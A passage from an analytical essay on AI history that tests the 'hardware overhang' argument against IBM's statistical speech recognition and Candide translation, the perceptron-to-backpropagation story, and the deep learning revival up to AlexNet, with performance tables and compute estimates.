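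When a recording fits "over there" and "over their" equally well, the first factor is the same for both. If "there" follows "over" fifty times as often as "their" does in the training text, the program scores "over there" fifty times as high, without using any rule of grammar.

All of this depends on text that a computer can read, and in the 1970s there was hardly any. *Twenty Years of Bitext* (Brown and Mercer, 2013), a talk by two members of the group, describes the search for it. The researchers wanted natural English with a vocabulary of only a thousand words. IBM's manuals used too many different words, and so did the Voice of America's broadcasts in simplified English. The group hired typists to copy out children's books and got about a million words, but the vocabulary was again too large. Finally they obtained the Patent Office's files on lasers, which yielded a million and a half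 words in suitable sentences. They later acquired 20 million words of news from the Associated Press, 60 million from a printer of Braille books and about 100 million from legal depositions. The depositions came from the antitrust suit that the Justice Department filed against IBM in 1969 and dropped thirteen years later. IBM had employed hundreds of keypunch operators to put the testimony onto cards for its defense.

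By 1984 the group had a system that could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, according to Communications of the ACM, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. If that means ten hours for a sentence that takes four seconds to say, the system was about 9,000 times too slow for dictation. With compute per dollar doubling every 18 months, closing that gap through faster hardware alone would have taken about twenty years.

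The gap closed sooner than that. *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), from Bell Labs, describes commercial equipment that could recognize several thousand separately spoken words from a familiar speaker. Faster hardware over those six years accounts for a factor of about 16. If the commercial equipment kept up with the speaker, the remaining factor of several hundred came from other sources, such as better search methods, specialized chips, or the easier task of recognizing words with pauses between them. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech.

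Speech recognition doesn't fit the claim that software stalled while hardware improved quickly. Its most important method matured in the 1970s and early 1980s at a company that government cuts could not affect, and accuracy and speed then rose for at least fifteen years. In *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, Price (1998) described remarkable progress over the previous ten years, but performance significantly worse than a person's. The next large gains came with the neural networks of 2009 to 2012.

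### From speech to translation

In the 1980s John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, heard from a stranger on a plane that the Canadian parliament kept its proceedings on computer in both English and French. IBM's speech group took the data and at first used only the English half, for its language models. According to Brown and Mercer, they started using the French in 1987 or 1988, while Jelinek was on vacation and couldn't object.

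Their idea was to treat French as if it were a distorted recording of English. Given a French sentence $f$, the program looks for the English sentence $e$ that most probably lies behind it:

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e} \; P(f \mid e)\,P(e)$$

This is the equation used for speech recognition, with the French sentence in place of the sound. The language model $P(e)$ gives higher probabilities to good English, and the translation model $P(f \mid e)$ gives higher probabilities when the English has the right meaning.

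*The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes how the resulting program, Candide, learned its translation model. At the start, every French word is an equally likely translation of every English word. The program then goes through millions of sentence pairs and adjusts the probabilities to make the observed French more likely. "Chien" appears in sentences whose English versions contain both "the" and "dog". But "the" also appears in many sentences without "chien", so on each pass more of the probability moves to "dog". The researchers trained five models, each starting from the results of the one before. The later models allow for word order and for English words that become several French words, as when "not" becomes "ne ... pas".

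In 1988, a reviewer of the group's first paper wrote that the statistical approach had been "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950" and that "the crude force of computers is not science." The conference accepted the paper anyway. IBM was doing badly, and its head of computer science regarded translation as a luxury, so the group was relieved when government money returned through a three-year contract from ARPA (by then called DARPA).

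### Candide against Systran

ARPA tested its translation projects every year against programs already in commercial use. For French, the main rival was Systran, which uses hand-written rules and dictionaries. Systran comes directly from the research that ALPAC criticized. Its inventor, Peter Toma, left the Georgetown project in 1962, and according to Hutchins, one of the four samples of bad translation in ALPAC's report probably came from a forerunner of Systran. Other sponsors then funded the system. *Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992* (Pigott, 1993) covers sixteen years of work on it at the European Commission alone.

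*Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes the 1993 test. Eleven native English speakers marked, from one to five, translations of 22 French news and business articles. Fluency measures whether each sentence is well-formed English, and adequacy measures how much of the meaning of an expert's translation the marked translation conveys. The scores below are average marks divided by five. Students who translated the same kind of text by hand scored about 0.83 to 0.84.

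| System | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |

Candide wrote slightly better English than Systran but conveyed less of the meaning. Both systems improved over the year, and Systran's fluency rose slightly more than Candide's. On IBM's own test of a hundred short sentences from the Canadian parliament, Candide went from 45 correct translations to 62, but it had trained on that kind of text.

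The next evaluation, in January 1994, started the scale at 0 instead of 0.2, so an old score $s$ becomes $(5s-1)/4$. On the new scale, Candide's fluency rose from 0.39 in July 1992 to 0.48 in July 1993 and 0.52 in January 1994, and its adequacy rose from 0.47 to 0.59 to 0.64. Each measure rose by about a tenth of the scale per year in both intervals. This looks like steady progress, though the figures are rough because the articles and judges changed between tests. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) also reports that XLT, a commercial program, beat Candide on fluency, adequacy and comprehension. *Stone Soup and the French Room* (Wilks, 1994) concluded that IBM's approach had done better than many skeptics expected but had not equaled Systran.

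No common test covers the years before 1966, so nobody can directly calculate a discontinuity in machine translation. Systran is the best available substitute, because its development continued through the winter and shows roughly where uninterrupted work led. Compared with Systran, the return of American funding produced no jump, since Candide started at about the existing level and then improved at an ordinary rate.

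Candide reached that level quickly, however. In 1994 it was in its fifth year of development, while Systran had about thirty years of work behind it. This looks like the rapid catching up in Stein-Perlman's first model, which a measure of distance above trend misses. But Candide's developers used a method that had already spent fifteen years in speech recognition, rather than continuing Georgetown's work, so part of the apparent catching up is work done in speech recognition during the winter.

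Systran's record also suggests that progress had stopped partly for technical reasons. After thirty years of work, much of it with European money, rule-based translation was still worse than a student translator's. A funder decided on the American cut, but the groups that escaped it ran into the same technical obstacle.

### Processors, ideas or text

Training Candide took about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen IBM workstations, or ten days. If each workstation ran at 30 MIPS, Moravec's figure for AI programs in 1994, the same job would take about twelve years on a 1 MIPS machine. In the mid-1960s such a machine cost up to $10 million, so the $12 or $13 million the government had spent on translation research might have bought only one. By the late 1980s the same sum would have bought about 1,200 workstations of 1 MIPS each, enough to do the training in four days.

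Memory would have been an even worse problem. Candide's training text contained about 75 million different three-word sequences. The CDC 6600, a supercomputer of the 1960s, could hold 256,000 numbers. It would have needed about 300 times as much memory just to hold one count for each sequence. Candide could not have run on pre-winter hardware in anything like its later form, and a hardware overhang had built up by the time the work began.

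Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, long before the hardware could support it. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993) note that researchers soon abandoned the idea for philosophical and theoretical reasons, but that on the computers of the day it was "surely doomed to computational starvation" in any case. They thought a well-equipped workstation was now enough. Between 1949 and 1993, most experts looked for other solutions. Yngve thought a program would have to understand what it was translating, and Locke (1975), in *Machine Translation*, still gave the computer's inability to predict meaning as the obstacle. The 1988 reviewer treated the statistical approach as a failure, although nobody had been able to try it properly. Faster computers alone don't correct this kind of mistake, because somebody has to think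 the old idea is worth another try. In this case it was outsiders who, as Brown and Mercer admit, knew no linguistics.

The third candidate is text, which existed in large quantities on paper in the 1960s. According to ALPAC, government agencies spent $1.3 million in a year at the Joint Publications Research Service, which charged $16 per 1,000 English words. That would buy about 80 million words of human translation a year from one agency. Candide trained on 2.2 million sentence pairs, or about 44 million words in each language at 20 words a sentence. Fifteen typists working at 3,000 words an hour could have typed in both languages in about a year. With enough effort, researchers could therefore have had the text in 1966, but no computer at the time could have used it.

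Twenty years later the position had reversed. IBM had the computers, and the group took whatever text it could find. Electronic text had become a second input that, like hardware, accumulated for reasons unrelated to AI. Parliaments, news agencies and IBM's own lawyers were storing their words on computers, and a pause in translation research did not slow this. When someone asked Mercer why the group had moved from speech to translation, he answered that it was probably because of the Canadian data.

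Even then Candide was short of text. Of its 75 million three-word sequences, 54 million occurred only once, too few times to give a good estimate of their probability. Processing power was also still a constraint. Berger and colleagues restricted their most context-sensitive translation model to the 2,000 most common English words because training it took so much computer time. But they also found that only 5 percent of Candide's errors arose because the program failed to find the sentence its own models rated highest. In the other 95 percent, the models rated a bad translation above a good one. A faster search would not have fixed those errors, but better models and more text might have. *Candide* (DellaPietra and DellaPietra, 1994) reports that the system improved in 1993 after the team enlarged the vocabularies, reworked the grammar and retrained on more text, including 100 million words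 of news. The separate effects of these changes cannot be determined.

The overhang in translation therefore began later than the winter. A project needed affordable workstations, a large bilingual text in electronic form and methods from speech recognition, and it could not have had all three before the 1980s. The IBM group tried the French text at most a few years after all three became available. Counting the overhang from 1966 would greatly exaggerate how much progress researchers could have made sooner.

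Researchers also took a long time to make use of the text that had accumulated. At the 2013 workshop where Brown and Mercer spoke, the translation researcher Bob Moore said that for twenty years the field had mainly been catching up with the amount of electronic text available. Philip Resnik, who chaired the discussion, said it was depressing to spend a year on an interesting idea and then get a bigger improvement by doubling the training text. Each doubling needed bigger machines and programs that could handle it, so translation improved gradually as researchers used more of the text. Brown had left the field in 1993 and stopped following it, and when he finally looked, two decades of these improvements shocked him. His reaction shows how gradual progress can look like a sudden jump to someone who has not followed it.

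The closest case to a sudden release of idle hardware came in 2004, and it did not follow a winter. Franz Och had built a statistical translation system at the University of Southern California that took a few days to translate a single test sentence. In Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), he recalls that his team was short of both processors and memory. Google, which was trying to hire him, had data centers full of both, and its web crawler could collect translated pages automatically. Och expected the move to advance his project by several years overnight. This was not a measured result, but if he was even roughly right, a training overhang of several years can exist in an active field because the people with the best method don't have the biggest computers.

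## Neural networks after the book Perceptrons, 1969 to 1989

Researchers gave up on neural networks in the 1960s because nobody knew how to train a network with more than one adjustable layer. The method that revived the field in 1986 needed so little computation that a 1970 computer could have run a demonstration of it. IBM's statistical translation program, by contrast, could not have run on any computer of the 1960s.

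Each connection between a neural network's units has an adjustable strength, or weight. A training procedure shows the network examples and changes the weights when the output is wrong. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University built the best-known early machine of this kind, the Mark I Perceptron, in the late 1950s with money from the Office of Naval Research. According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), the machine had a grid of 20 by 20 light sensors, 512 "association units" that each took input from up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. Only the weights between the association units and the output units could change.

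### What one layer of weights cannot do

An output unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. With two inputs, both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit computes "and", meaning it switches on only when both inputs are on. Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights can do a task, his training procedure will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

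For some tasks no such weights exist. The exclusive-or function should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on, which puts four conditions on the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

- Neither input on, unit off: $0 \le \theta$
- First input on, unit on: $w_1 > \theta$
- Second input on, unit on: $w_2 > \theta$
- Both inputs on, unit off: $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$

The second and third conditions together give $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the fourth condition. A faster computer can't fix this, but the network can compute exclusive-or with an extra unit between the inputs and the output. The extra unit comes on only when both inputs are on, and then sends a signal of −2 to the output unit, which has a threshold of 0.5. Units in this position are now called hidden units.

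Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. J. K. Hawkins had already made the book's point about exclusive-or in a 1961 review. The book's theorems concern perceptrons with association units, and how much of a picture a single unit must take input from. For a perceptron to tell whether the number of dark points is odd (exclusive-or is the case with two points), at least one association unit must take input from the entire picture. For it to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, some unit must take input from more and more points as the picture grows, many hundreds of them on a grid of 100 by 100.

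When each unit takes input from only a small patch, the proof uses the exclusive-or argument. Minsky and Papert drew a figure in two pieces that becomes one piece if its left end changes, or if its right end changes, but not if both do. To classify these figures correctly, the perceptron needs each change alone to push the total over the threshold. Both changes together then push it further over, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as one piece.

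All this concerns networks with one layer of adjustable weights. About training deeper ones, Minsky and Papert offered only a pessimistic intuition.

### Why the work stopped

In 1989 Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, and the dates they gave don't fit the popular account that *Perceptrons* ended neural network research. Minsky had encouraged that account in 1981, saying that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those."

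Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford knew by 1962 that it needed a way to train two adjustable layers. The group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded," as Widrow put it, and moved to adaptive filters and antennas in the mid-1960s, where its one-layer method worked well. A second group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran out of money for its network in 1966 and switched to working on a robot. Only Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons in 1969. In 1962 he had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including training the deeper layers and telling a figure from its background.

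Rosenblatt was short of money well before the book came out. Marvin Denicoff, then at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his office could give a project $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Rosenblatt never persuaded ARPA to fund him. A colleague at Cornell blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the collapse of his remaining grants, but that law applied to the 1970 budget, and the other groups had left by then. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

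Competition from symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, also mattered. The AI laboratories that ARPA favored worked on symbolic AI and had most of the access to digital computers. Minsky and Papert could point out that a short conventional program solves the problems that defeat a perceptron. *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how the book came to be seen as proof that the whole neural network approach should be abandoned. Olazaran argues that this official reading came from symbolic AI researchers' need to establish their field as legitimate, with its own claim on resources.

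That explains well why a result about one layer discredited networks with several, but less well why the work stopped in the first place. Olazaran holds that technical superiority is produced by a controversy and so can't settle it, but the people he interviewed described an ordinary technical failure. Widrow said he left because of a lack of success, and Marshall Yovits, one of the Navy's program managers, doubted that Rosenblatt could have done anything useful with a bigger machine. More money in 1965 would have bought more association units, but there would still have been no way to learn what they should detect. The book probably made it harder to return to the field but had little to do with people leaving it.

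### How backpropagation works

The missing method for training networks with hidden units was backpropagation. When such a network gives a wrong answer, the error of each output unit is obvious, but how much each hidden unit contributed to it is not. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) shows how to calculate that contribution.

1. Run the network forward. Unit $j$ receives the total $x_j = \sum_i w_{ji} y_i$ from the units below it and produces the output $y_j = 1/(1+e^{-x_j})$. This is a smooth version of the old on-off threshold.
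2. Measure the error by comparing each output with the desired value $d_j$: $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (y_j - d_j)^2$.
3. For each output unit, find how the error responds to its total input: $\delta_j = (y_j - d_j)\,y_j(1-y_j)$.
4. Pass these numbers down through the same connections. For a hidden unit $i$, $\delta_i = y_i(1-y_i)\sum_j w_{ji}\delta_j$. Repeat for each lower layer.
5. Change every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error: $\Delta w_{ji} = -\varepsilon\,\delta_j y_i$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant.

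The function in the first step must be smooth because an on-off unit usually doesn't respond to a tiny change in a weight, which leaves no slope to follow. Backpropagation finds the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass per correction. Finding them by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take 600 extra runs per correction in a network with 600 weights.

Backpropagation can get stuck at a set of weights that no small change improves, even though much better weights exist. Minsky expected this problem to make the method unworkable. Rumelhart and colleagues found that it rarely happened, and that adding a few extra connections usually fixed it.

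### Fifteen years on the shelf

Backpropagation has no single date of invention. Control engineers used closely related calculations in the 1950s and 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa in Finland and Paul Werbos at Harvard derived the method independently in the 1970s, as Papernotes' *Backprop* also reports. Linnainmaa's version appeared in 1970 and dealt with rounding errors in computer programs, not neural networks.

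Werbos had neural networks in mind when he developed backpropagation. He told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky called it unpromising. Werbos then wrote a short paper on training multilayer perceptrons, but his thesis committee didn't think it was enough for a doctorate. The thesis he finished in 1974 applied the method to political forecasting instead. In 1981 he asked a manager at MIT for support to try it on neural networks, but the manager turned him down. David Parker had a similar idea in about 1982, and Yann LeCun published one in France in 1985. In 1986 Rumelhart, who said he had never heard of Werbos, and his colleagues published the version that caught on.

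Minsky and Papert, who wrote *Perceptrons*, gave Olazaran different answers about whether the computers of 1970 were good enough. Minsky remembered Werbos's idea and thought it impractical because it needed about 100,000 repetitions and computers were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert said the experiments of 1986 were so small that anybody could have done them in the 1960s.

The published figures show that Papert was right about the demonstrations. In one, a network with six inputs and two hidden units learned to recognize symmetrical patterns. It took 1,425 sweeps through 64 patterns, or 91,200 presentations, so Minsky's number was about right. But the network has only 17 adjustable values. The entire run would take about a minute and a half at 1 MIPS, the speed at which AI's computers were stuck in those years, assuming six arithmetic operations per value at each presentation and ten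 instructions per operation. In the larger demonstration, a network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, and correctly filled in four relationships it had never seen. On the same assumptions, that run would take about an hour and a half.

So the delay had more than one cause, and they took effect at different times. Until about 1970 it was an algorithmic stall, since capable people with working machines were looking for the method and failed to find it. From then until the mid-1980s it was mostly a failure of diffusion. The method existed, a PDP-10 could have shown that it worked, and the one person known to be promoting it for neural networks couldn't find a backer. That three groups came up with it within about four years suggests it wasn't very hard to find once people wanted it again. (The early researchers wanted it too, but they were attached to on-off units. Werbos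 recalled Minsky objecting that everyone knew neurons worked that way.)

Useful applications were another matter, and for those computers did set a limit.

### The revival and the digit reader

According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the 1986 paper popularized backpropagation and set off a new wave of enthusiasm. Conference attendance reflects this enthusiasm. Olazaran reports 60 people at a neural network meeting in 1985, 160 at its successor in 1986, 1,500 at a new international conference in 1987 and 2,200 at the next one in 1988. DARPA commissioned a study that proposed spending $390 million over eight years, but approved $33 million over 28 months, partly to find out whether neural networks beat existing methods.

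The early systems had mixed success. NETtalk learned to turn written English into speech sounds, but nobody took it to market, and a defender of the rival rule-based product pointed out that the product's rules had taken only three years' work. A backgammon network beat seven other programs at a computer tournament in London in 1989. Networks for reading sonar echoes, forecasting demand for airline seats and predicting the structure of proteins were mostly still research projects.

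The best documented of these networks read handwritten digits. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network at Bell Labs on digits from real American mail. They used 7,291 digits for training and another 2,007 for testing, each reduced to a 16-by-16-pixel grayscale image. The network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 adjustable parameters, and many of its connections shared the same weights, so it detected the same features across the whole image. Training took 23 passes through the data and three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The trained network misread 102 of the test digits, or 5 percent.

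At that rate, if errors are independent, the network would read all five digits of a ZIP code correctly about 77 percent of the time. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), by the same group, reports a 1 percent error rate when the network could refuse about 9 percent of the digits. This is more useful to a post office, which can pass refused digits to a clerk, but nearly four in ten ZIP codes would contain at least one refusal. Postal Service contractors had done the difficult work of finding the ZIP code on the envelope and separating its digits. The technology reached commercial check-reading machines in 1996, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

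Sun rated the 4/260 at about 10 MIPS, so the same training would have taken about a month at 1 MIPS. A run that long was hardly possible on a shared PDP-10, but by the early 1980s a determined group could have dedicated a Vax to it. If Werbos had found a backer in 1971, the small demonstrations might have come fifteen years sooner, and the digit reader perhaps five to eight years sooner.

This advance is better described as a modest start than as the jump that the overhang argument predicts. The field went from learning exclusive-or to reading zip codes on mail in a few years, which was remarkably fast, but the progress came from the new method, and the compute was ordinary. Each of the 167,693 presentations took about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions in the forward pass. Allowing twice as much again for the backward pass, the training took about $6 \times 10^{10}$ operations.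 That is almost exactly on the trend for learning systems that Sevilla and colleagues fitted across the winter, though a system this famous may have helped to determine the trend. Even the Mark I had more input points, 400 against 256. The supercomputers of 1990 were about a hundred times as fast as the Sun workstation and would have finished the training in under an hour if the program had suited them. Researchers therefore returned to neural networks without using most of the computing power that had accumulated since 1969.

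### The 1989 network on a 2022 laptop

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit reader and then improved it with techniques developed in the 33 years since. The original data seemed to be lost, so he took the same number of digits from a later collection, MNIST, and shrank them to the same size. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop, compared with three days on the original Sun workstation, a speedup of about 3,000 times.

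He changed the methods one after another, keeping each change as he went. Separately, he tried a training set about seven times as large.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's replica | 82 |
| + modern error measure for classification | 87 |
| + modern rule for updating weights | 72 |
| + slightly shifted copies of the images, 60 passes | 43 |
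| + random switching-off of units (dropout), simpler units, 80 passes | 32 |
| Replica with 50,000 training digits and the old methods | 54 |
| 50,000 training digits and the new methods | 24 |

Better methods alone removed 61 percent of the replica's errors, more data alone removed 34 percent, and both together removed 71 percent. How much each contributed depends on which is added first. Once the new methods were in place, the extra data removed only a quarter of the remaining errors, presumably because training on shifted copies of old images gives some of the same benefit as training on new ones.

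Faster hardware alone removed none of the errors, because the same network trained 3,000 times faster makes the same mistakes. But the other gains depended on faster hardware. Training for 80 passes instead of 23 would have taken more than ten days on the Sun. The run with 50,000 digits and the old methods used 100 passes, or 30 times as many presentations as the original, and would have taken about three months in 1989. Finding out which changes work also takes repeated trials, and a hundred trials of the original network take two and a half hours on the laptop and most of a year on the Sun.

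The experiment has other limits as a way to divide the credit. The replica made 20 fewer errors than the original, so its digits may have been easier, and Karpathy had to guess some details of the design. He judged every change on the same 2,007 digits, which overstates the benefit of the changes he kept, and the gap between 32 errors and 24 could easily be due to chance. He also knew in advance what to try, including dropout, which dates from 2012. Researchers in 1989 might have needed many years and much faster machines to come up with it.

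The main problem is that the network stayed small, with only 9,760 adjustable values. Some of the most important later inventions help only in much larger networks, so the test can't measure their benefit or what a larger network would have gained from the hardware. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements at about 1.5 percent error. He thought that if he were sent back to 1989 with all his knowledge, the lack of a bigger computer would eventually stop him.

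## Neural networks from the 1990s slump to the results of 2012

The second slump in neural networks fits the overhang argument better than any other AI winter. By 1990 researchers had backpropagation and a convolutional network (one that detects the same small features anywhere in an image) that could read zip codes. Most of the field then spent nearly two decades on other methods, while the amount of compute a dollar could buy grew thousands of times larger. When a few groups returned to large networks between 2009 and 2012, their systems outperformed the best existing ones in both speech recognition and image classification.

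### Out of fashion

Neural networks gradually fell out of favor. Understanding AI reports that progress stalled after the early successes, when LeCun and others tried them on larger and more complex images. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, a method with tidier mathematics that looks for the widest gap between two classes of examples. Communications of the ACM describes a flurry of interest in the mid-1990s, but neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. Researchers joked that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title hurt its chances at NIPS, a conference founded in 1987 for work on neural networks. As late as 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a system that learns everything from examples gives no insight into how to design one.

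There was also a technical reason. In backpropagation, the error signal that reaches a hidden unit includes the factor $y(1-y)$, which is at most 1/4. Unless the weights are large enough to compensate, the signal shrinks at least fourfold at each layer down. After seven layers it is more than 16,000 times weaker, and the lowest layers hardly learn. Many researchers concluded that nobody could train a deep network (one with many hidden layers) from random starting weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton rejected that conclusion in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), their paper on the network that won that year's image contest.

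A few groups kept going, including those of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano. They put much of their effort into learning from unlabeled data, with little success on the benchmarks other researchers cared about. Since the groups that persisted did not get much further than those that left, the obstacle was probably technical. This winter was therefore mostly an internal pause, the kind Shulman and Sandberg's argument is about.

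But slow computers were part of the technical obstacle. In 2010 the Lugano group asked why nobody had trained a very large network of the ordinary kind. It answered that deep networks looked no better than shallow ones at first, and that finding out whether they only needed more training could take weeks or months on a standard computer. The mistaken belief that deep networks were no better survived partly because testing it took so long.

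### Graphics cards that anyone could program

An ordinary processor mostly works through its instructions in order. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has hundreds of small execution units that draw different parts of a video game's screen at the same time. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, work that can also be split into many small independent calculations.

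Before Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, researchers who wanted to use a GPU for neural networks had to express the problem as a series of drawing operations. A few did so from about 2005, with modest gains in speed. CUDA let them program Nvidia's GPUs in a language much like C. Demand was very low, and Understanding AI notes that downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a speech network. Hinton told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards and then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

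Graphics cards are one of the clearest cases of idle hardware in the history of AI. Gamers had paid for the development of the cards, which were cheap and widely available. Once CUDA existed, a student could use one for a neural network.

### An old method on handwritten digits

The Lugano group ran the experiment it thought was missing. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used ordinary backpropagation on a GTX 280 graphics card to train five plain networks, with two to nine hidden layers and no convolution. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test digits. Before each pass, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped every training image, so the same picture almost never appeared twice.

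The best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. After 114.5 hours of training, it misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35 percent. More elaborate methods had set the previous records of 0.40 percent in 2003 and 0.39 percent in 2006, but the difference between 39 errors and 35 could easily be chance. The better comparison is with a plain network from 2003 that had one hidden layer of 800 units. Greater size, more layers and heavier training halved its error rate of 0.70 percent.

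The graphics card trained the network about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Without it, the best run would have taken just over six months. In the late 1990s, when processors were at least 20 times slower still, it would have taken more than ten years. The experiment was therefore impractical for most of the slump, then possible but very slow for a few years before the cards arrived. It also used a newer technique, elastic warping of the images, which dates from 2003.

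A year later, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) combined several such networks and reduced the error to 0.31 percent, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*. By AI Impacts' formula, the 2010 result was 8 years ahead of the trend set by the 2003 and 2006 records, and the 2011 result was 19 years ahead. These numbers mean very little, because the earlier trend is based on a change of one in the last digit of the error rate over three years.

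### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

Speech recognizers of the 2000s still used hidden Markov models, the method IBM had developed in the 1970s. They used Gaussian mixtures, which add up many bell-shaped curves, to score how well a slice of sound fitted each state of the model. Researchers had tried neural networks with one hidden layer for this job around 1990, but the networks had not done well enough to replace the mixtures. Hinton's group now tried networks with up to eight hidden layers.

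*New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the first result, a 2009 network, as only slightly better than the best existing single system on the same small test. According to Communications of the ACM, Hinton and two students then took only months to match a system that Microsoft had worked on for more than a decade. This resembles how IBM's Candide caught up with Systran in translation.

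The larger gains came when researchers moved to bigger tasks. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) compares the percentage of words that several systems got wrong on two test sets for Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations.

| System | Training speech | Test set 1 | Test set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 27.4 | 23.6 |
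| Network with one hidden layer | 309 hours | 29.4 | 26.0 |
| The same, also given neighboring slices of sound | 309 hours | 25.7 | 22.4 |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 hours | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| The same, after further refinements | 309 hours | 18.5 | 16.1 |
| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker, several passes | 2,000 hours | 18.6 | 17.1 |

The deep network made about a third fewer errors than the mixtures trained on the same speech, and roughly matched a more elaborate system trained on nearly seven times as much. The third and fourth rows give the most informative comparison, because the two networks have the same number of adjustable values, about 45 million, and the same training data. Spreading the values over seven layers instead of one removed almost a quarter of the errors. This was an improvement in method, but researchers could have tried it at any time after 1986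 if they had had enough computing power for the training.

Switchboard was also the most favorable of the five large tasks that Hinton and colleagues report. On YouTube videos the error rate fell from 52.3 to 47.6 percent, and on broadcast news only from 18.8 to 17.5.

The revival began with pretraining, a technique introduced in 2006. Before backpropagation starts, the program trains the network one layer at a time to model its input, without any labels, which gives the weights a sensible starting point. Pretraining proved less important to the advance than it first seemed. On Switchboard it reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point, and researchers soon found that with plenty of labeled speech they could leave it out if they chose the size of the random starting weights carefully. Training was so slow, even on GPUs, that for some time nobody could run enough experiments to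 learn which parts of the method mattered.

This evidence favors the overhang argument. The new algorithm got people to try deep networks again, but most of the benefit then came from things that depended more on computing power than on the algorithm. Still, researchers had to know how to scale the starting weights, and the networks improved a great deal when they predicted thousands of finely divided speech states, which speech researchers had worked out for older systems during the slump.

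### AlexNet

In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog. A program gets five guesses for each photograph and makes an error if none is right. The best entry had an error rate of 28.2 percent in 2010, the contest's first year, and 25.8 percent in 2011. Both winners used support vector machines to classify the photographs from hand-designed features.

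In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network now known as AlexNet in the ImageNet challenge. It had five convolutional layers, three fully connected ones and 60 million adjustable values. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs, going through the set about 90 times, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent, and averaging five of them gave 16.4 percent. The often quoted 15.3 percent comes from an average that included networks first trained on 15 million extra images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the runner-up's error rate as 26.2 percent, slightly worse than that of the previous year's winner.

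The general design dates from the 1980s, but several details were new:

- Each unit computed $\max(0, x)$ in place of the smooth S-shaped function. The slope of this function is 1 for any positive input, so the error signal no longer shrinks fourfold at each layer. On a smaller task, a network of this kind learned six times as fast as one with S-shaped units.
- During training, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers for each image. This technique, dropout, stops units from relying on each other too closely and so reduces overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples.
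- The program trained on shifted and mirrored pieces of each photograph, with slight changes in color.

### Three years ahead of trend, or thirteen

AlexNet looks like the jump that the overhang argument predicts, and AI Impacts' formula puts a size on it. From 2010 to 2011, the best error rate fell by $28.2 - 25.8 = 2.4$ points. At that rate it would have reached 23.4 percent in 2012, so the discontinuity is

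$$D = \frac{23.4 - 16.4}{2.4} \approx 2.9 \text{ years}$$

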